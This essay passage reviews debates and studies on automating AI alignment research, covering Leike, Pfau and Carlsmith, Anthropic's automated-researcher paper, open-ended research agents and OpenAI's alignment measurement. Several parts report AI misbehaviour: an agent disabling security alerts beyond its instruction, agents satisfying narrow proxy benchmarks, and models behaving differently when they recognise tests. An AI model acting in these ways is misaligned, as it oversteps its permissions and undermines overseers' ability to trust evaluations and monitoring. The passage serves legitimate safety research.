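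An AI system's research may also be harder to check than that of an equally skilled human colleague. Carlsmith notes that people often have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good research rather than to please a reviewer. They have less such evidence about an AI system, so they have to rely more on the work itself. He adds that alignment researchers disagree about which existing research in their field is good.

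Developers who aim to build a trustworthy AI researcher also need someone to establish that they have succeeded. In *Automation collapse*, Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton argue that a scheme for automating safety research deserves the same scrutiny as any other scheme people design, and that developers should write a safety case for the whole arrangement, including the agent that runs the research and the environment it works in. Leike's proposal would make this judgement easier, because the system is less capable than a superintelligence and works in a field its judges know. They would still have to judge its motives and reliability without known correct answers to check against.

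### The exchange between Leike and Pfau

Jacob Pfau, who worked on both the debate safety case and the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, commented on Leike's post. He shared some of Leike's optimism about AI speeding up alignment research, but argued that errors of judgement were a bigger obstacle than whether models have good enough taste on average.

Pfau's first concern was correlated error. He argued that human science is trustworthy because different groups work independently, make different mistakes and criticise one another. If one model or a few closely related models do most of a field's research, nobody is left to provide an independent check. Leike agreed that this was worth worrying about. He expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, which would let them notice correlated errors and change their instructions to the models.

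This works for errors that people recognise when they see them, such as the revealing file name. One corrected instruction could then fix the same mistake in every copy of the model, which is easier than correcting it across a whole human field. It doesn't help with an assumption the reviewers share.

Pfau also argued that researchers cannot check the fuzzy judgements separately from the rest of the research. A model that writes research code decides what to plot, how to organise the code and which patterns to mention, and it makes too many such decisions for anyone to check them all. Leike replied that most of these decisions arguably don't matter much, but conceded that getting models to do better on fuzzy tasks was one of the weakest points in the plan.

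Both can be right, because a few decisions may matter a lot while most don't. For example, choosing a bad colour for a chart is harmless compared with leaving out the one chart that shows a problem. A reviewer who knew in advance which decisions mattered could check only those. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing reviewers by having one agent hide errors in a body of research for people and other agents to look for.

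Pfau's third concern was that models' judgement may become less reliable as they surpass people. Models can now learn from human writing how checkable work relates to less formal judgement, for example how a proof relates to a good explanation of it. No such examples exist beyond the range of human work, so training will depend more on people's preferences, which Pfau considers a much less reliable signal. Leike answered that a human-level researcher doesn't have to go far beyond human work, and that developers can collect data from alignment researchers doing the same job. He would leave the problem of going further to the automated researcher.

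In his response, Pfau said he was more worried that models would become too good in ways people couldn't understand. Experienced researchers develop a sense of what is worth pursuing, but they find it hard to put into words. A model that produces many papers' worth of work in a week might develop this sense much faster. People would then have to let it choose research directions for reasons they can't check, or give up much of the speed that made automation attractive.

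An automated researcher may not stay at human level overall, because it could be no better than a person at any single task and still have learned from far more research than any person has read. Leike's plan is safest if developers keep the system's reasons understandable, even if that slows the system down.

### Number-go-up, normal science and conceptual research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it, which helps locate the disagreement. In *number-go-up* work, people mainly ask whether an agreed metric has improved, such as how accurately a model predicts text or how often it flatters users. In *normal science*, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. In *conceptual research*, such as philosophy or thinking about the distant future, no experiment or formal method could settle the question in time, so people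 can only think and argue about it.

The categories depend on how people check the work, not on how much imagination it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity required new concepts, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

Carlsmith's category of normal science shows why some fuzzy work may be safe to automate. No metric can determine whether an experiment is interesting, but scientists have a fairly good record of judging such questions. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is like this, including experiments in which researchers train models to misbehave or trace how a model produces an answer. This research has some advantages over biology, since researchers can look inside a model and run experiments at the speed of a computer. He is much less hopeful about conceptual research, where people have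 long disagreed and made less clear progress.

Safety assessments are partly conceptual. Carlsmith says that even if all the evidence comes from experiments, someone has to combine different kinds of it into an accurate estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about this task. But Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building a human-level alignment researcher won't require major conceptual advances, and he wants to use automated empirical research to improve how people evaluate conceptual research.

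To test debate or another oversight method, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then have physicists from other fields try to reproduce those results with the model's help. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them. Carlsmith doesn't assume that the methods will work, and he doubts that a large team of untrained crowd workers could evaluate new string theory, even if AI systems debated it for them and divided it into small tasks.

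These experiments could show which methods deserve more trust, and automation would allow many more of them. The last step remains conceptual, because someone has to decide whether success with string theory is good evidence that a method can judge a new model's motives.

### Ten failures with a score

Automated alignment research has produced its strongest results so far on problems where a score measures progress. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a paper from Anthropic, covers ten such problems, including deception, sycophancy and making up facts. For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train a small open-weight model to behave better. They read a shared survey of the literature, proposed methods and saw one another's scores. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

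The score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero if a method failed to improve on any one of them. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Claude's methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten problems, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

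When the agents tried to improve on only one benchmark instead of several, the resulting method didn't work more generally. This supports Leike's proposal to refine a measure until it is hard to exploit, but it also shows how easily agents can satisfy a narrow proxy without fixing the problem.

The comparison with people is less informative. The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each but couldn't test and revise their ideas. Claude's best method did better on all seven problems that people worked on. But it was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck probably raised its score, as the researchers acknowledge.

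The agents' methods were also very similar. On sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% trained it on comparisons between better and worse answers. This did little harm here, because a failure of the common approach would have shown up in the benchmark scores. In a safety assessment without such scores, a large set of studies nearly all using the same method would resemble the example of ten studies that share one assumption.

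One experiment resembled the plan to have each model align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on Petri, an automated audit. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so the 65% may partly reflect how well its data suited that audit. The researchers didn't test whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

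A version of the report on Anthropic's blog says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper is more careful, contrasting benchmarks chosen in advance with open-ended human judgement. The agents still relied on people's decision that these benchmarks measured deception or sycophancy well enough. The researchers also point out that some failures are too new or rare to have a benchmark, so agents would have no score to improve. Others may appear only when a model works for days, which would make each experiment slow.

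### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work without a fixed metric. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting changes in the data given to a model that analyses tables. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write its own paper on each question. One of the original authors then graded each of Claude's papers.

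The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers' only help was fixing one software bug. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the human authors, but gave up on them after small, weak experiments. On the personas question, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the tables question, the agent tested a few signals inside the model and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal would work. The grader called this "a huge leap". A safety researcher who made the same mistake would conclude that a model had no hidden goal because a few tests failed to find one.

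AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human graders, but mixed the most serious with many minor ones. The agents usually responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than changing their approach. Their own reviewing system never recommended accepting a draft. This might mean models can recognise good research before they can produce it, which would help developers train better researchers. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

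Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents even dropped more exciting claims when their experiments didn't support them. The failures therefore came from poor judgement rather than deception. Bowkis and colleagues consider this same kind of failure, but here the graders found the errors readily, as we would expect from Leike's argument when people can still read the research.

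The graders had unusual advantages, though, because they had spent months on the same questions. Nobody will have worked out the answer beforehand when an agent assesses a new model. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they helped write the evaluation. The sample is also small, although GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when the researchers gave it one of the questions.

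### Measuring alignment at OpenAI

Developers already have to combine different kinds of evidence about their models. In December 2026, OpenAI said that it runs fixed tests for known problems, monitors models during training and real work, and has AI agents search for new ways to make a model misbehave. Monitoring has caught failures that a test designer might not have imagined. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering monitoring notifications.

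OpenAI argues that the three sources together provide stronger evidence than any one alone. How much stronger depends on whether they can fail for the same reason. Fixed tests and replays of real tasks with simulated tools both rely on the model behaving in a test as it would in use. It may not do so if it recognises a fixed test or notices inconsistencies in a replay. Monitoring real work avoids this problem, but the monitors can miss misbehaviour, and rare failures may take a long time to appear.

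OpenAI has tested part of this assumption by comparing models' behaviour in tests and in real use. To the researchers' surprise, models that often reasoned about how they were being tested were more likely to respect warnings in real use than in similar tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. The tests were therefore useful for comparing models, but they didn't give the accurate rate of misbehaviour that a safety assessment needs to estimate a probability.

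In the illustration, this kind of comparison is more useful than another ten tests because it can lower the chance that a shared assumption is false. OpenAI cautions that evidence sufficient for one generation of models may not be sufficient for the next, so developers will have to keep making such comparisons. They can make them only for misbehaviour mild enough to risk in real use, and must judge whether the results also apply to failures too serious to risk.
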